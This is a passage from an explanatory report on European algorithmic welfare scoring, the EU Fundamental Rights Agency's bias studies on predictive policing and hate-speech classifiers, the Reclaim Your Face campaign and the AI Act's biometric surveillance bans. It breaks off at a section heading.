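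Campaigners understandably preferred this example to SyRI, since it had identifiable victims, a minister who admitted the violations and a government that fell. Lawmakers who know only the algorithmic part of the story may regulate scoring and leave harsh benefit laws unchanged.

Amnesty was dissatisfied even with the Dutch response to discrimination. NL Times' *Dutch government not eliminating risks of ethnic profiling* (2024) reports Amnesty's finding that the government had still not taken effective and binding measures, and that people waited more than a year for a decision on their complaints. On 8 May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risked discrimination.

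### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to show that it could do better with Smart Check, a model that assessed welfare applications. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, the model calculated a risk score from municipal data such as address, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims, and marked high-scoring applications for investigation. None of these data points is a protected characteristic, but each can correlate with one and so act as a proxy for it. Most single parents are women, for example, so a model that uses family composition can disadvantage women even if it has no data on sex.

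A common test for such bias compares how often a model wrongly flags honest applicants from different groups. If it flags 120 of every 1,000 honest women but only 80 of every 1,000 honest men, honest women are 50% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Developers can adjust the model until the rates match in their test data, but the gap may reopen when new people apply.

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model for assessing applications, in 2021 and revised it after tests revealed bias, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). In a pilot with real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. It then gave MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* several versions of the model and data on its assessments of real applications. The city had found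 Smart Check ineffective as well as unfair in the pilot, so even a fair version might have failed the necessity test.

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) asks whether such programs can ever be fair. Paul de Koning, a consultant for the city, saw Smart Check as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, saw it as a threat to claimants' rights that no technical adjustment could remove.

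The outcome does not settle their disagreement. Amsterdam looked for bias, found it and stopped, which the tax authority had failed to do for years, so the safeguards arguably worked. But the city tried hard to build a fair model and failed, though one pilot cannot show that nobody could succeed. The Max Planck Society also describes research on what benefit recipients think of AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

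### The challenge to the French scoring system

France's national family benefits fund, Cnaf, scores claimants on a far larger scale. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the system analyses data on more than 32 million people every month and calculates more than 13 million scores, which the fund uses to choose whom to check. Having a low income, being unemployed, or receiving the minimum income benefit or disability benefits raises the score.

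In October 2024 La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and 14 other organisations challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They argue that it processes too much personal data and discriminates against disadvantaged people. In a brief to the court, La Quadrature du Net also argues that targeting single-parent families is direct discrimination on grounds of sex. The French ombudsman confirmed the discrimination in an October 2025 opinion. Ten more organisations, including EDRi and AlgorithmWatch, joined the case in January 2026.

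The plaintiffs have much better evidence than those in the SyRI case did. They obtained a 2025 internal Cnaf study that they say acknowledges the algorithm's discriminatory effects. Cnaf replaced its 2018 model in January 2026 and published the new source code, but La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that the study covers both versions. The coalition expected a hearing in spring 2026 and wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice for a Europe-wide ruling.

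Cnaf presents the new model as a reform. Its *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) describes an ethics committee, a charter and a commitment to openness. Cnaf also argues that the model helps to limit overpayments, which claimants would have to repay, and to find people who have received too little. This is a serious argument, especially after the Dutch experience, because claimants owe less when an overpayment is found early.

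Even so, a working group of the fund's ethics committee doubted that Cnaf could avoid a debate about random checks. According to notes published by Cnaf, the group thought in November 2025 that such models carried a high risk of litigation across Europe, and that Cnaf would need a very rigorous justification if it did not use random selection. Members of the Assemblée nationale proposed an amendment to require random checks whenever there was no specific indication of fraud, regardless of family situation, income or type of benefit.

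Random selection would give every claimant the same chance of a check. If the model predicts errors at all, random selection would also find fewer of them per check, so more people who had made no error would be investigated. It would have done little for the Dutch parents, since anyone selected would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule.

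## The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's research on algorithms

In the Dutch and French cases, outsiders had to work out what an algorithm was doing when an authority was already using it. The EU Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) has studied more generally how such systems go wrong, by interviewing people who work with them and by building its own algorithms. According to FBK Magazine, the agency draws on expertise in law, social science and statistics to analyse data, identify trends and advise policymakers. It has no enforcement powers, so its findings have an effect only if lawmakers, regulators or campaigners act on them.

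### The first interview studies

FRA (2019) began with facial recognition in policing. The software compares the measured features of one face with those of others, which yields a probable match at best. Even a system that wrongly matches only one passer-by in 1,000 would give the police 100 false matches a day at a large station where it scans 100,000 people daily. According to Biometric Update's *EU rights agency urges authorities to seriously consider biometric facial identification risks*, the agency advises authorities to allow for this margin of error, write rights requirements into purchasing contracts, assess a system's impact and let independent bodies monitor it closely.

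The evidence behind this paper was thin. FRA held eleven interviews between March and May 2019 and had no detailed EU-wide data on how intrusive people find facial recognition. The paper's section *Fundamental rights implications of using live facial recognition* relies on a 2015 survey of 1,227 non-EU nationals at seven border crossings, of whom 26% called it humiliating to provide a facial image at the border and 18% considered it very intrusive. The survey is weak evidence on cameras that scan a street unnoticed, because travellers at a border know they are facing a camera.

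FRA's *Getting the Future Right* (2020) had a much larger sample. Ecorys, the consultancy that did the fieldwork, reports 91 interviews in *The Safeguarding of Fundamental Rights during the increasing use of AI*. The interviews covered social benefits, predictive policing, health services and targeted advertising. Interviewees stressed that the results of complex machine learning are often very hard to understand and explain, the same obstacle that Dutch officials and parents had faced. FRA asked the EU to clarify how existing rules apply to AI, and asked organisations to assess how their systems could interfere with people's rights. But the agency relied on what practitioners knew and were willing to tell it, and did not test any of their systems.

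### How patrols and crime records feed each other

In 2015, most travellers FRA asked about automated border checks hoped that machines would discriminate less than human guards. FRA's *Bias in Algorithms* (2022) gives reasons to doubt this. Its introduction attributes the false accusations against about 26,000 parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to algorithms, which greatly overstates software's role. The experiments that follow are more careful. One simulates predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur and the police send patrols there.

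Police records include crimes that victims or witnesses report and crimes that officers notice. Officers' observations depend on where they patrol. If predictive policing software is trained on these records and its forecasts also determine where officers go, those forecasts affect the data used for later ones. FRA calls this a feedback loop. In a runaway loop, one district ends up with nearly all the patrols regardless of how much crime it has.

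Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with 100 crimes a week in each. It has ten patrols, and each notices four crimes a week. Residents report no crimes. For historical reasons, four patrols start in North and six in South, so officers record 16 crimes in North and 24 in South.

If the police divide patrols in proportion to recorded crime, North still gets 40% of them and South 60%. The imbalance persists without growing, and the police always record 50% more crime in South than in North.

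Now suppose the software overreacts to differences in the data by moving one patrol each week to the district with more recorded crime.

| Round | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Recorded in North | Recorded in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 28 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

By the fifth round, North has no patrols and no recorded crime, although 100 crimes still happen there every week. An official who checked the forecasts against the records would find that every forecast matched.

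Reports from the public can correct the error because they do not depend on patrols. If residents of each district report 20 crimes a week that officers miss, and the police go back to allocating patrols in proportion to recorded crime, they record 36 crimes in North and 44 in South in the first week. The gap in patrols then halves every week, from 2 to 1 to 0.5. But if residents report 10 crimes a week in North and 30 in South, the patrols settle at 2.5 for North and 7.5 for South, even though the two districts have the same amount of crime.

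The loop can also escalate without any machine learning. If nobody reports crimes and South actually has 10% more crime than North, each patrol in South notices 10% more. Allocating patrols in proportion to the crime they notice then multiplies the ratio of South's patrols to North's by 1.1 every week. If each area starts with five patrols, South has more than ten times as many as North after 25 weeks.

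### What the policing simulation found

FRA ran its simulation on artificial data, with about 200 crimes a month and weekly updates. It varied how often people reported crimes, how easily officers could notice them and how crime was really distributed. It also compared proportional sharing with naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning method based on conditional probabilities.

In one run, two districts had the same crime rate but started with 20% and 80% of the patrols. Proportional sharing kept them at 20% and 80%. With naive Bayes, the second district had every patrol after about 40 weeks. FRA then gave both districts equal crime and equal patrols and ran naive Bayes ten times. All the patrols ended up in the first district in five runs and in the second in the other five. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. Since there was no real difference between the districts,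 the software had amplified chance variation.

The visibility of crimes also mattered. When nobody reported crimes, the patrols could all go to the district with less crime because its crimes were easier to notice. Officers on the street may see a drug deal but will rarely see tax fraud.

FRA's second simulation was closer to real software. It used a published model that treats crime rather like earthquakes, assuming that one burglary makes another nearby more likely. A team that included a co-founder of the American company PredPol introduced the model to policing in 2011, though it is unclear how closely the company's product resembles it. FRA divided a fictitious city into 25 areas and sent five times as many police to the areas with the highest forecasts. Even when the historical records matched the true crime rates exactly, the model overestimated crime in those areas after a year. Correcting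 old records is therefore not enough to prevent bias, because the patrols reintroduce it.

FRA had some success with regularisation, a mathematical restriction that prevents extreme forecasts. It also recommends raising reporting rates, which depends partly on trust in the police. Another option is downsampling, which leaves some crimes noticed by officers out of the data to compensate for where they were looking.

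FRA's simulation does not establish how often such loops occur in European cities. FRA assumed that a patrol makes the detection of a crime five times as likely and that police record only a third of crimes. It also left out human decisions, though it acknowledges that real officers would question the results and consider many other factors. One version used figures on car theft in 138 parts of Berlin, but records of car theft probably depend much less on patrols than the simulation assumes, because owners who want the insurance money have a good reason to report the theft. The loop seems more plausible for drug offences.

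Some field evidence suggests that police attention is uneven. In FRA's 2019 survey, 22% of people in the EU who considered themselves part of an ethnic minority had been stopped by police in the previous year, compared with 13% of others. The survey data cannot show whether software caused this difference. FRA could not examine commercial systems directly because companies keep them secret, so a simulation was one of its few options.

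### How the word "Muslim" changes a classifier's verdict

The other experiment in *Bias in Algorithms* concerned software that detects offensive speech. Platforms rely on it because they have too many posts for people to read. Of the hate speech Facebook acted on, the share it found before any user reported it rose from 38% in early 2018 to 96% in early 2022. If the software misses abuse, the people targeted remain exposed to it. Flagging harmless posts can restrict freedom of expression, and doing so more often for one religion or ethnic group can be discriminatory.

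FRA built nine classifiers, three each in English, German and Italian. It trained them on more than 90,000 English, about 42,000 German and about 40,000 Italian social media posts that people had labelled as offensive or not. The simplest type is based only on which words occur in a post, not their order. It gives each word a weight, adds the weights to get a total z, and turns z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>).

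An identity term, meaning a word for a group of people, can decide the result, as an example with invented weights shows. Suppose the total starts at −1 and the words "I" and "am" add nothing. "Buddhist" adds 0.2, while "Muslim" adds 3 because it appeared in many hateful posts in the training data. "I am Buddhist" then has a total of −0.8, which gives a 31% probability of being offensive. "I am Muslim" has a total of 2, which gives a probability of 88%. With a threshold of 50%, the software flags only "I am Muslim".

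To measure this effect, the researchers wrote templates such as "I am […]" and "I hate all […]" and filled the gaps with different identity terms. They produced about 7,300 sentences in English and twice as many in each of the other languages, where nouns have masculine and feminine forms. Because the rest of the sentence stayed the same, any difference in the results came from the identity term. The false positive rate is the share of inoffensive sentences that the software flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of offensive sentences that it missed.

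| Language | Terms with high false positive rates | Average rate across three classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| English | Muslim, gay, Jew | 60%, 51% and 38% |
| German | Refugee, Muslim, foreigner, Roma | At least one in three; highest for "refugee" |
| Italian | Muslim, African, Jew, foreigner, Roma, Nigerian | 66–85% |

The English classifiers also missed about 11–20% of offensive sentences about Muslims, gay people and Jews, but about half of those about most other groups. One Italian classifier put the probability that a call to kill all Africans was offensive at close to 100%, but close to zero for the same sentence about Europeans. Single words could also distort the results. Adding the word "love" to "Kill all Europeans" lowered one English classifier's estimated probability that the sentence was offensive from 73% to 45%.

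More advanced methods reduced some biases and introduced others. The second type of classifier used word embeddings, which represent words as numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar values. The third used a language model that other developers had trained on a large body of text. The simplest English classifier gave "I am Jewish" a 9% probability of being offensive, but the one with the language model gave it 86%. This matters to anyone who builds on a general-purpose model, because the bias came with the model and the builder may have no documentation that would reveal it.

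Gender had a smaller and less consistent effect. In Italian, the second type wrongly flagged 63% of sentences with masculine terms and 55% with feminine ones, while the third type flagged 27% and 40%.

Most of the test sentences were very short, so the identity term was often the only informative word, and the 60% figure for "Muslim" does not mean that a platform would flag 60% of Muslims' harmless posts. Error rates were much lower when FRA used real tweets to compare how the English classifiers treated different dialects. The classifiers wrongly flagged 5–6% of the harmless posts most likely to be in African American English and 3–4% of those least likely to be. FRA warns that software identifies dialects unreliably in short texts.

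Equal error rates are not always the right goal. FRA accepts that flagging almost every post with the word "Muslim" might be tolerable if well-trained people read each one before acting, and that it could help to catch abuse of a group that suffers a lot of it. It wants each system tested in actual use and concludes that automatic deletion of hate speech may fail such a test. In January 2026, after interviewing people who deal with online terrorist content, FRA reported that moderation can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. This finding supports part of the concern about biased algorithms, but the study covers decisions by authorities and platforms in general, so it does not isolate the effect of software.

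### How organisations assess high-risk systems

The agency had recommended assessments in every earlier study, and it next examined whether organisations knew how to carry them out. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, all areas that the AI Act treats as high-risk. The study drew on 38 interviews with suppliers, users and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. That averages fewer than two interviews per area in each country, too few to compare countries or estimate how common a practice is.

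FRA's (2025) press release gives as the main finding that many people in the field do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. The timing may partly explain this. Slides by van der Have (2025), in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, show that the fieldwork took place in 2024, while the EU was adopting the AI Act, and that interviewees were uncertain about the Act. FRA also warned that the Act's broad definitions of AI and high-risk AI could create loopholes. An organisation that successfully argues that its system is not high-risk has no duty to carry out the assessment.

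In September 2026, FRA returned to facial recognition with better evidence than it had in 2019. For its report on remote biometric identification, it observed police at work, interviewed officers and other experts, and surveyed the public in selected countries. FRA accepts that the technology can protect people from crime, but wants a comprehensive law in place before police use it. It says the law should define the permitted purposes, limit the identification of people at peaceful assemblies and political gatherings, and provide for independent oversight.

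The most capable AI models hardly feature in these studies. The 2022 experiment used BERT-type language models, which can classify text but cannot hold a conversation or carry out tasks. A current chatbot would very probably recognise "I am Muslim" as harmless, though it might have subtler biases that FRA's templates would not detect. The studies concentrate on people affected by decisions, such as asylum seekers, job applicants and benefit claimants, and so hardly cover unreleased models. FRA does look beyond harms that have already happened, and *Towards a stronger future for fundamental rights in Europe* (2026) presents a new report on changes that could affect rights by 2040.

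### Influence on the AI Act

FRA commissioned the interviews for *Getting the Future Right* as part of its input into the EU's AI legislation, and published the report four months before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It is hard to tell how much difference the report made, since many other bodies were also asking for rights safeguards.

*Bias in Algorithms* appeared after the proposal for the AI Act, which already contained two provisions on algorithmic bias. One required developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to address feedback loops. The other allowed them to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. FRA used its experiments to argue for both provisions and for compulsory assessments before and during use. The Act as adopted in 2024 kept the two provisions and added a duty for some users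 of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights.

The feedback-loop rule has a gap because the proposal classified only forecasts about individual people as high-risk, while the software FRA simulated makes forecasts about places. The EU's data protection rules for police may not apply to place-based software either, because it usually uses aggregate statistics and no personal data. A resident of a heavily patrolled district could therefore be harmed by a feedback loop without the protections that these laws give to someone with a personal risk score.

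### The claim that 83% of Europeans oppose sharing face data

Campaigners have used FRA's surveys as well as its experiments. Reclaim Your Face, a campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance, stated in the annex to its citizens' initiative that 83% of Europeans oppose giving their face data to the authorities and 94% oppose giving it to companies or other private bodies. The campaign's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, which includes the annex text, attributes both figures to an FRA survey.

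The survey involved about 35,000 interviews in the EU, the United Kingdom and North Macedonia. According to FRA's *Your rights matter* (2020), respondents saw a list of eight kinds of personal information, including "your facial image for identity purposes", and chose those they would "be willing to provide to use a service" from a public administration or a private company. Only 6% chose the facial image for private companies, and the campaign's 94% is the remainder. The 83% presumably comes from the same subtraction, with 17% willing to provide the image to a public administration. This fits the early results in *EU Citizens Reluctant to Share their Biometric Data with Public Authorities*, which reported that less than two in ten were willing to give authorities biometric data.

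The arithmetic therefore seems to be right, but the campaign changed the meaning. Someone who does not select an item has not necessarily said they oppose sharing it. The same subtraction would imply that 37% of Europeans are against giving a public administration their home address and 42% are against revealing their citizenship to it, although hardly anyone can deal with a public office without doing so. The question also did not mention the police, cameras in public places or identification without a person's knowledge, which are the campaign's main concerns. The survey cannot show whether people who would refuse to provide a facial image in return for a service would object even more to a hidden scan, or would make an exception for a police search for a murderer.

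Only about one in six people in the EU said they were willing to give a public administration their facial image to use a service. The share varied widely between countries. In Malta, half of respondents would provide a facial image to government bodies, the second-highest share after Cyprus, as Lovin Malta's *What Privacy?* reports.

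## Reclaim Your Face and the campaign against biometric surveillance

Reclaim Your Face, the campaign that overstated FRA's survey figures, wanted the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance, its term for untargeted or arbitrarily targeted biometric monitoring of public spaces. It gathered less than a tenth of the signatures it needed. The AI Act nevertheless bans one form of this surveillance, but with exceptions for the police that the campaign had tried to prevent.

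### The citizens' initiative

A European Citizens' Initiative is an official petition asking the Commission to propose a law. According to Biometric Update's *EU citizens initiative calls for ban on biometric mass surveillance systems*, the Commission must respond within six months if organisers collect a million signatures in a year from at least seven member states. It can still decline to propose a law. A country counts towards the seven only if enough of its nationals sign, and the minimum depends on how many members it elects to the European Parliament. Only EU nationals can sign, but Reclaim Your Face notes that they may live anywhere.

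EDRi and its partners launched the campaign in November 2020 with 12 groups, and the Commission registered the initiative on 7 January 2021. EDRi's *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021) presents registration as an achievement because many politicians and analysts had said that the EU had no power to impose such a ban. This slightly overstates the significance of registration, since the Commission refuses it only when an initiative is manifestly outside its powers.

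Organisers began collecting signatures on 17 February 2021. The EU extended the deadlines for initiatives during the pandemic, and Reclaim Your Face's *Statement of Support Form for the European Citizens' Initiative* (2021) gives 1 August 2022 as the closing date. According to Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?*, 78,092 people had signed by then. Almost 30,000 of them were German.

In its closing account, *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), the campaign noted that only six of the 90 initiatives started by then had reached a million signatures. All six had used targeted advertising on social media, which Reclaim Your Face refused to use because it objects to the tracking involved. It probably lost many signatures as a result, but its total was so low that other causes must have contributed.

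The Commission therefore never had to reply. The campaign still claimed considerable political influence, citing an unnamed insider at an EU advisory committee who called it the "most politically powerful ECI ever". It also listed national successes. Karlsruhe dropped a plan for cameras that would detect conspicuous behaviour after a local group complained, and the Portuguese and Serbian governments withdrew bills on video surveillance.

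It is difficult to say how much of this would have happened anyway. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, with a partial ban on live face recognition, only two months after the first signatures. The campaign's influence is easier to see in Parliament. In May 2022, after campaigners met key members and sent a letter from 53 organisations, both of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act announced they supported a ban.

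### The argument for a full ban

The first premise is that remote biometric identification ends anonymity in public. In June 2021, the heads of the EU's two data protection bodies said that using the technology in public places "means the end of anonymity in those places", as Computer Weekly reported. Police systems currently compare faces with a watchlist, so passers-by who are not on it remain anonymous. But the police could identify many more people with the same cameras by using a longer list, and nobody in the street would notice.

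Campaigners also argue that people who expect to be identified will stay away from protests. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a man's rights to private life and free expression. He had carried a cardboard figure of an imprisoned activist on the Moscow metro, and the police identified him with face recognition and arrested him. The case shows that the danger is real, but the court did not hold that police may never use the technology. Campaigners have offered little evidence of how many people such cameras deter in a democracy.

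A third premise is that the software makes mistakes, and more of them with some groups than others. AlgorithmWatch's *Reclaim Your Face* cites mounting evidence of inaccuracy. This is the weakest of the premises as an argument for a permanent ban, because developers can improve software. Even a perfectly accurate system would threaten anonymity and protest, perhaps more than an inaccurate one.

The final premise is that no safeguard can make untargeted scanning acceptable. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the EDPS object that such a system processes the data of an indiscriminate number of people to identify only a few. They add that nobody has worked out how to inform all these people properly. They also expect that the number of suspects will almost always be "high enough" to justify continuous scanning, whatever conditions the law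 sets.

The case for a full ban depends on this last premise, because a court order or a shorter watchlist might deal with much of the rest. Bavarian interior minister Joachim Herrmann's answer is that the police would immediately delete photos that produce no match, according to Biometric Update's *Bavarian Interior Minister wants live facial recognition at German train stations*. Deletion makes the intrusion less severe, but the scan still needs to be justified, and proportionality normally depends on the circumstances of each case. Someone who wants to ban every use must therefore believe either that scanning a crowd is never proportionate or that authorities will not keep to narrow exceptions.

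### Why an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts

Suppose 200,000 people pass through a railway station every day. The police have a watchlist of 1,000 people, ten of whom come through the station. The software recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other passengers.

Wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of almost 200,000 people produces about 20 false alerts a day. With the 9 correct alerts, the police receive 29, so the probability that an alert is correct is 9/29, or 31%. The software is right about nearly everyone, but false alerts outnumber correct ones because so few passengers are on the list.

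If the software misidentifies members of one minority three times as often as other people, and they make up a fifth of the passengers, 43% of the false alerts will be about them.

The police can set the software to require a closer match. This might cut false alerts from 20 to two a day, but the software might then recognise only six of the ten people on the list. Officers can also compare the two pictures themselves before stopping anyone, so a false alert need not lead to a false arrest.

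A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because each face on it is another chance of a mistake. With 1,000 names, one error per 10,000 passengers means roughly one error in 10 million comparisons. At that rate, police looking for a single missing girl could expect a false alert about once every 50 days. The base-rate argument is therefore strong against long lists of suspects but weak against a search for one person, although that search still involves scanning everybody.

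### The police case for exceptions

In October 2025, police in Frankfurt used live face recognition to find a missing 16-year-old girl who was in danger. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Helps Rescue Missing Teen in Frankfurt* (2025) collects press reports of the case and concludes that the system led directly to her rescue. Under a full ban, officers would have had to look for her by eye. Governments also have a duty to protect life, and an hour's delay can be decisive in a kidnapping.

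Supporters of the technology can add that officers have always compared faces with photographs of wanted people. Herrmann wants to use the technology for ordinary investigations as well and says the police "urgently need more opportunities" to do so, according to heise online's *Bavaria's interior minister calls for surveillance with live facial recognition*. Bavaria's data protection commissioner has serious reservations.

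One rescue does not show how often the system succeeds, how many people it scans for each success, or whether the police would have found the girl anyway. But the rights organisations mainly reply that exceptions expand. Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe* reports a digital rights group's warning that such police use would become "the rule and not the exception".

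Frankfurt offers some support for this. According to Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights litigation group, the police began in July 2025 with six cameras in the district around the main station. They have since added two locations in the city centre, but so far the stated purposes are still limited to terrorist threats, missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking.

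### How the demand fared in the EU institutions

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have banned the police from using live biometric identification in public, with a list of exceptions. The next day, the Commission asked the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor for an opinion, which they delivered on 18 June. They called for a general ban on the automated recognition of faces, gait, voices and other human features in public places, "in any context". The ban would cover private companies and retrospective identification, in which the police search recorded footage. They argued that the delay makes little difference to a protester, and that a system can identify thousands of people within a few hours.

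They also wanted to ban software that uses biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation. They would have banned emotion recognition too, except for certain uses in health and research. Their opinion was influential but not binding. They did not estimate how many victims or suspects the police would fail to find under such a ban.

On 6 October 2021 Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in policing by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. *EP Resolution on AI in Criminal Law and Policing* (Pingen, 2021) notes that the majority also saw great possibilities for AI in law enforcement, for example against money laundering and online sexual abuse. In *Our voices have been heard*, Reclaim Your Face celebrated the vote as a call for a ban, but the resolution was more qualified. Parliament asked for a permanent ban on recognising people in public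 by gait, voice and other features, but only for a moratorium on police face identification until the technology complied with fundamental rights. It also asked the Commission to ban any biometric processing by the police that leads to mass surveillance, but did not specify which uses do.

The May 2022 letter was more specific, with the 53 organisations asking Parliament to extend the ban to private companies and retrospective identification and to delete all the exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *Privacy advocates urge EU to prohibit ‘biometric mass surveillance’ with AI Act*. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a negotiating position that included a full ban on live identification in public.

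National governments would not accept Parliament's full ban. On 8 December 2023, during the final negotiations, dozens of groups accused governments of trying to legalise mass biometric surveillance in EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023). Parliament gave up the full ban after three days of talks, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. The ban in the final Act is closer to the Commission's original proposal than to Parliament's position, though the negotiators agreed on detailed conditions for the exceptions.

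### What the AI Act forbids and allows

The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), except for the row on retrospective identification, which summarises Article 26 of the Act.

| Practice | Forbidden | Still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification | Police use in publicly accessible spaces | Three police purposes, under conditions; other uses fall under the GDPR |
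| Retrospective identification | Untargeted police use with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person | Targeted police searches, under conditions |
| Emotion recognition | At work and in education | Medical and safety uses there; most uses elsewhere, including policing and migration |
| Biometric categorisation | Inferring a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Other categories; labelling lawfully acquired datasets; some police uses |
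| Face scraping | Using AI to build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted collection from the internet or CCTV | Collecting images of particular people |

Police may use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life or safety. They may also use it to find suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

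The police may do none of this until their member state passes a law allowing it, and a state may set stricter limits or keep the complete ban. The police must assess the impact on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain permission from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without permission and apply for it within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop and delete everything. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, and nobody may make a decision with adverse legal effects based on a match alone.

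Two scholars argue in Verfassungsblog that the exceptions are vague and the safeguards insufficient. Requiring a specific target excludes some of what campaigners feared, such as recording everyone who attends a demonstration, but it does not prevent the cameras from scanning everyone to find that target.

The conditions for retrospective identification are looser. The police need permission to search for a suspect, but they can ask for it up to 48 hours after starting. They do not need it for the initial identification of a suspect from facts linked to the crime. The search may concern any criminal offence. These duties are part of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed in 2026 to December 2027.

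Much therefore depends on how the Act separates live from retrospective identification. It treats "near-live" material as live and calls identification retrospective only after a "significant delay", which it does not define in minutes or hours. In a January 2025 letter, more than 20 groups asked for this delay to be at least 24 hours, according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation*. heise online's *Saxony and Berlin* describes a system that police used to investigate a gang stealing from safes. Theft without violence is not among the 16 crimes, so whether the Act allows police to use the system in such a case could depend entirely on how long they wait before matching the faces.

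The same groups feared that companies would sell emotion recognition as a health and safety tool. They also wanted the rule on categorisation to mention ethnicity and gender identity, both of which the Act omits.

### Clearview AI and the ban on face scraping

Clearview AI, an American company, built a face search engine for police forces from photographs it had collected online. In May 2021, campaign groups complained about the company to data protection authorities in five countries. Italy's authority fined Clearview €20 million in March 2022 and ordered it to erase its data on people in Italy. The Greek authority fined the company the same amount that July, after a complaint by Homo Digitalis, a member of the Reclaim Your Face coalition. The French authority fined it €20 million in October 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

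All of these authorities applied the GDPR, so this kind of scraping was already unlawful before the AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's separate ban also covers those who use such a system, and that fines under it can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A higher fine does little against a company that has no office in the EU and does not pay.

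The February 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* compare untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner. Posting a photograph on social media is not consent to its use in a face database. A company cannot avoid the ban by collecting facial images of one group of people after another until it has everyone's. But the guidelines treat searching the internet for matches to one uploaded picture as targeted, so the ban does not cover it.

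The rights groups had warned that companies such as Clearview and PimEyes, another face search engine, might escape the rules by claiming they do not store the images themselves. The guidelines partly address this by defining a database broadly, as any searchable collection of data that can be used to match faces.

German police also want to search the internet for faces, and the current governing parties agreed to allow it. A study commissioned by AlgorithmWatch concluded that the police could not lawfully build the necessary databases, according to heise online's *Study*.

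### The bans in practice up to late 2026

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026. The Commission acknowledged in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that many countries were still choosing their enforcement authorities in May 2026. It found too little practical experience to judge whether the bans work. Most of the governments it consulted saw no reason to change the list.

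Many respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted a wider ban on emotion recognition, especially in migration. The Commission replied that it had no evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people, though such evidence could hardly exist because the rules did not yet apply. It promised to keep monitoring the area. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent but left the biometric prohibitions unchanged.

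Hungary has posed the clearest challenge on protest. In March 2025 its parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and allowed the police to use face recognition to identify participants. Rights organisations argued that this broke the AI Act, but that depends partly on whether the police match the images quickly enough for the recognition to count as live.

Germany has moved away from the campaign's position more gradually. In November 2021 the parties forming its new government promised to rule out biometric recognition in public, which Reclaim Your Face counted among its successes. In July 2026 the Bundestag voted to let the federal police use live face recognition in certain emergencies. According to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*, too few members were present for the vote to be final, and the bill still needed approval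 from the chamber that represents the states. The bill's drafters modelled the new power on the exceptions in the AI Act.

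## Rights-based and risk-based regulation in the AI Act

The biometric bans fill only a few paragraphs of the AI Act. Most of the Act is risk-based regulation of systems that companies may sell and authorities may use, with rules that become stricter as the estimated risk rises. Rights organisations had asked for rights-based regulation, which starts from what people are entitled to, forbids certain interferences whatever their benefit, and gives those affected a remedy. Between 2021 and 2024 they won several changes to the text, but lawmakers kept the risk-based method.

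### How the Act sorts AI systems

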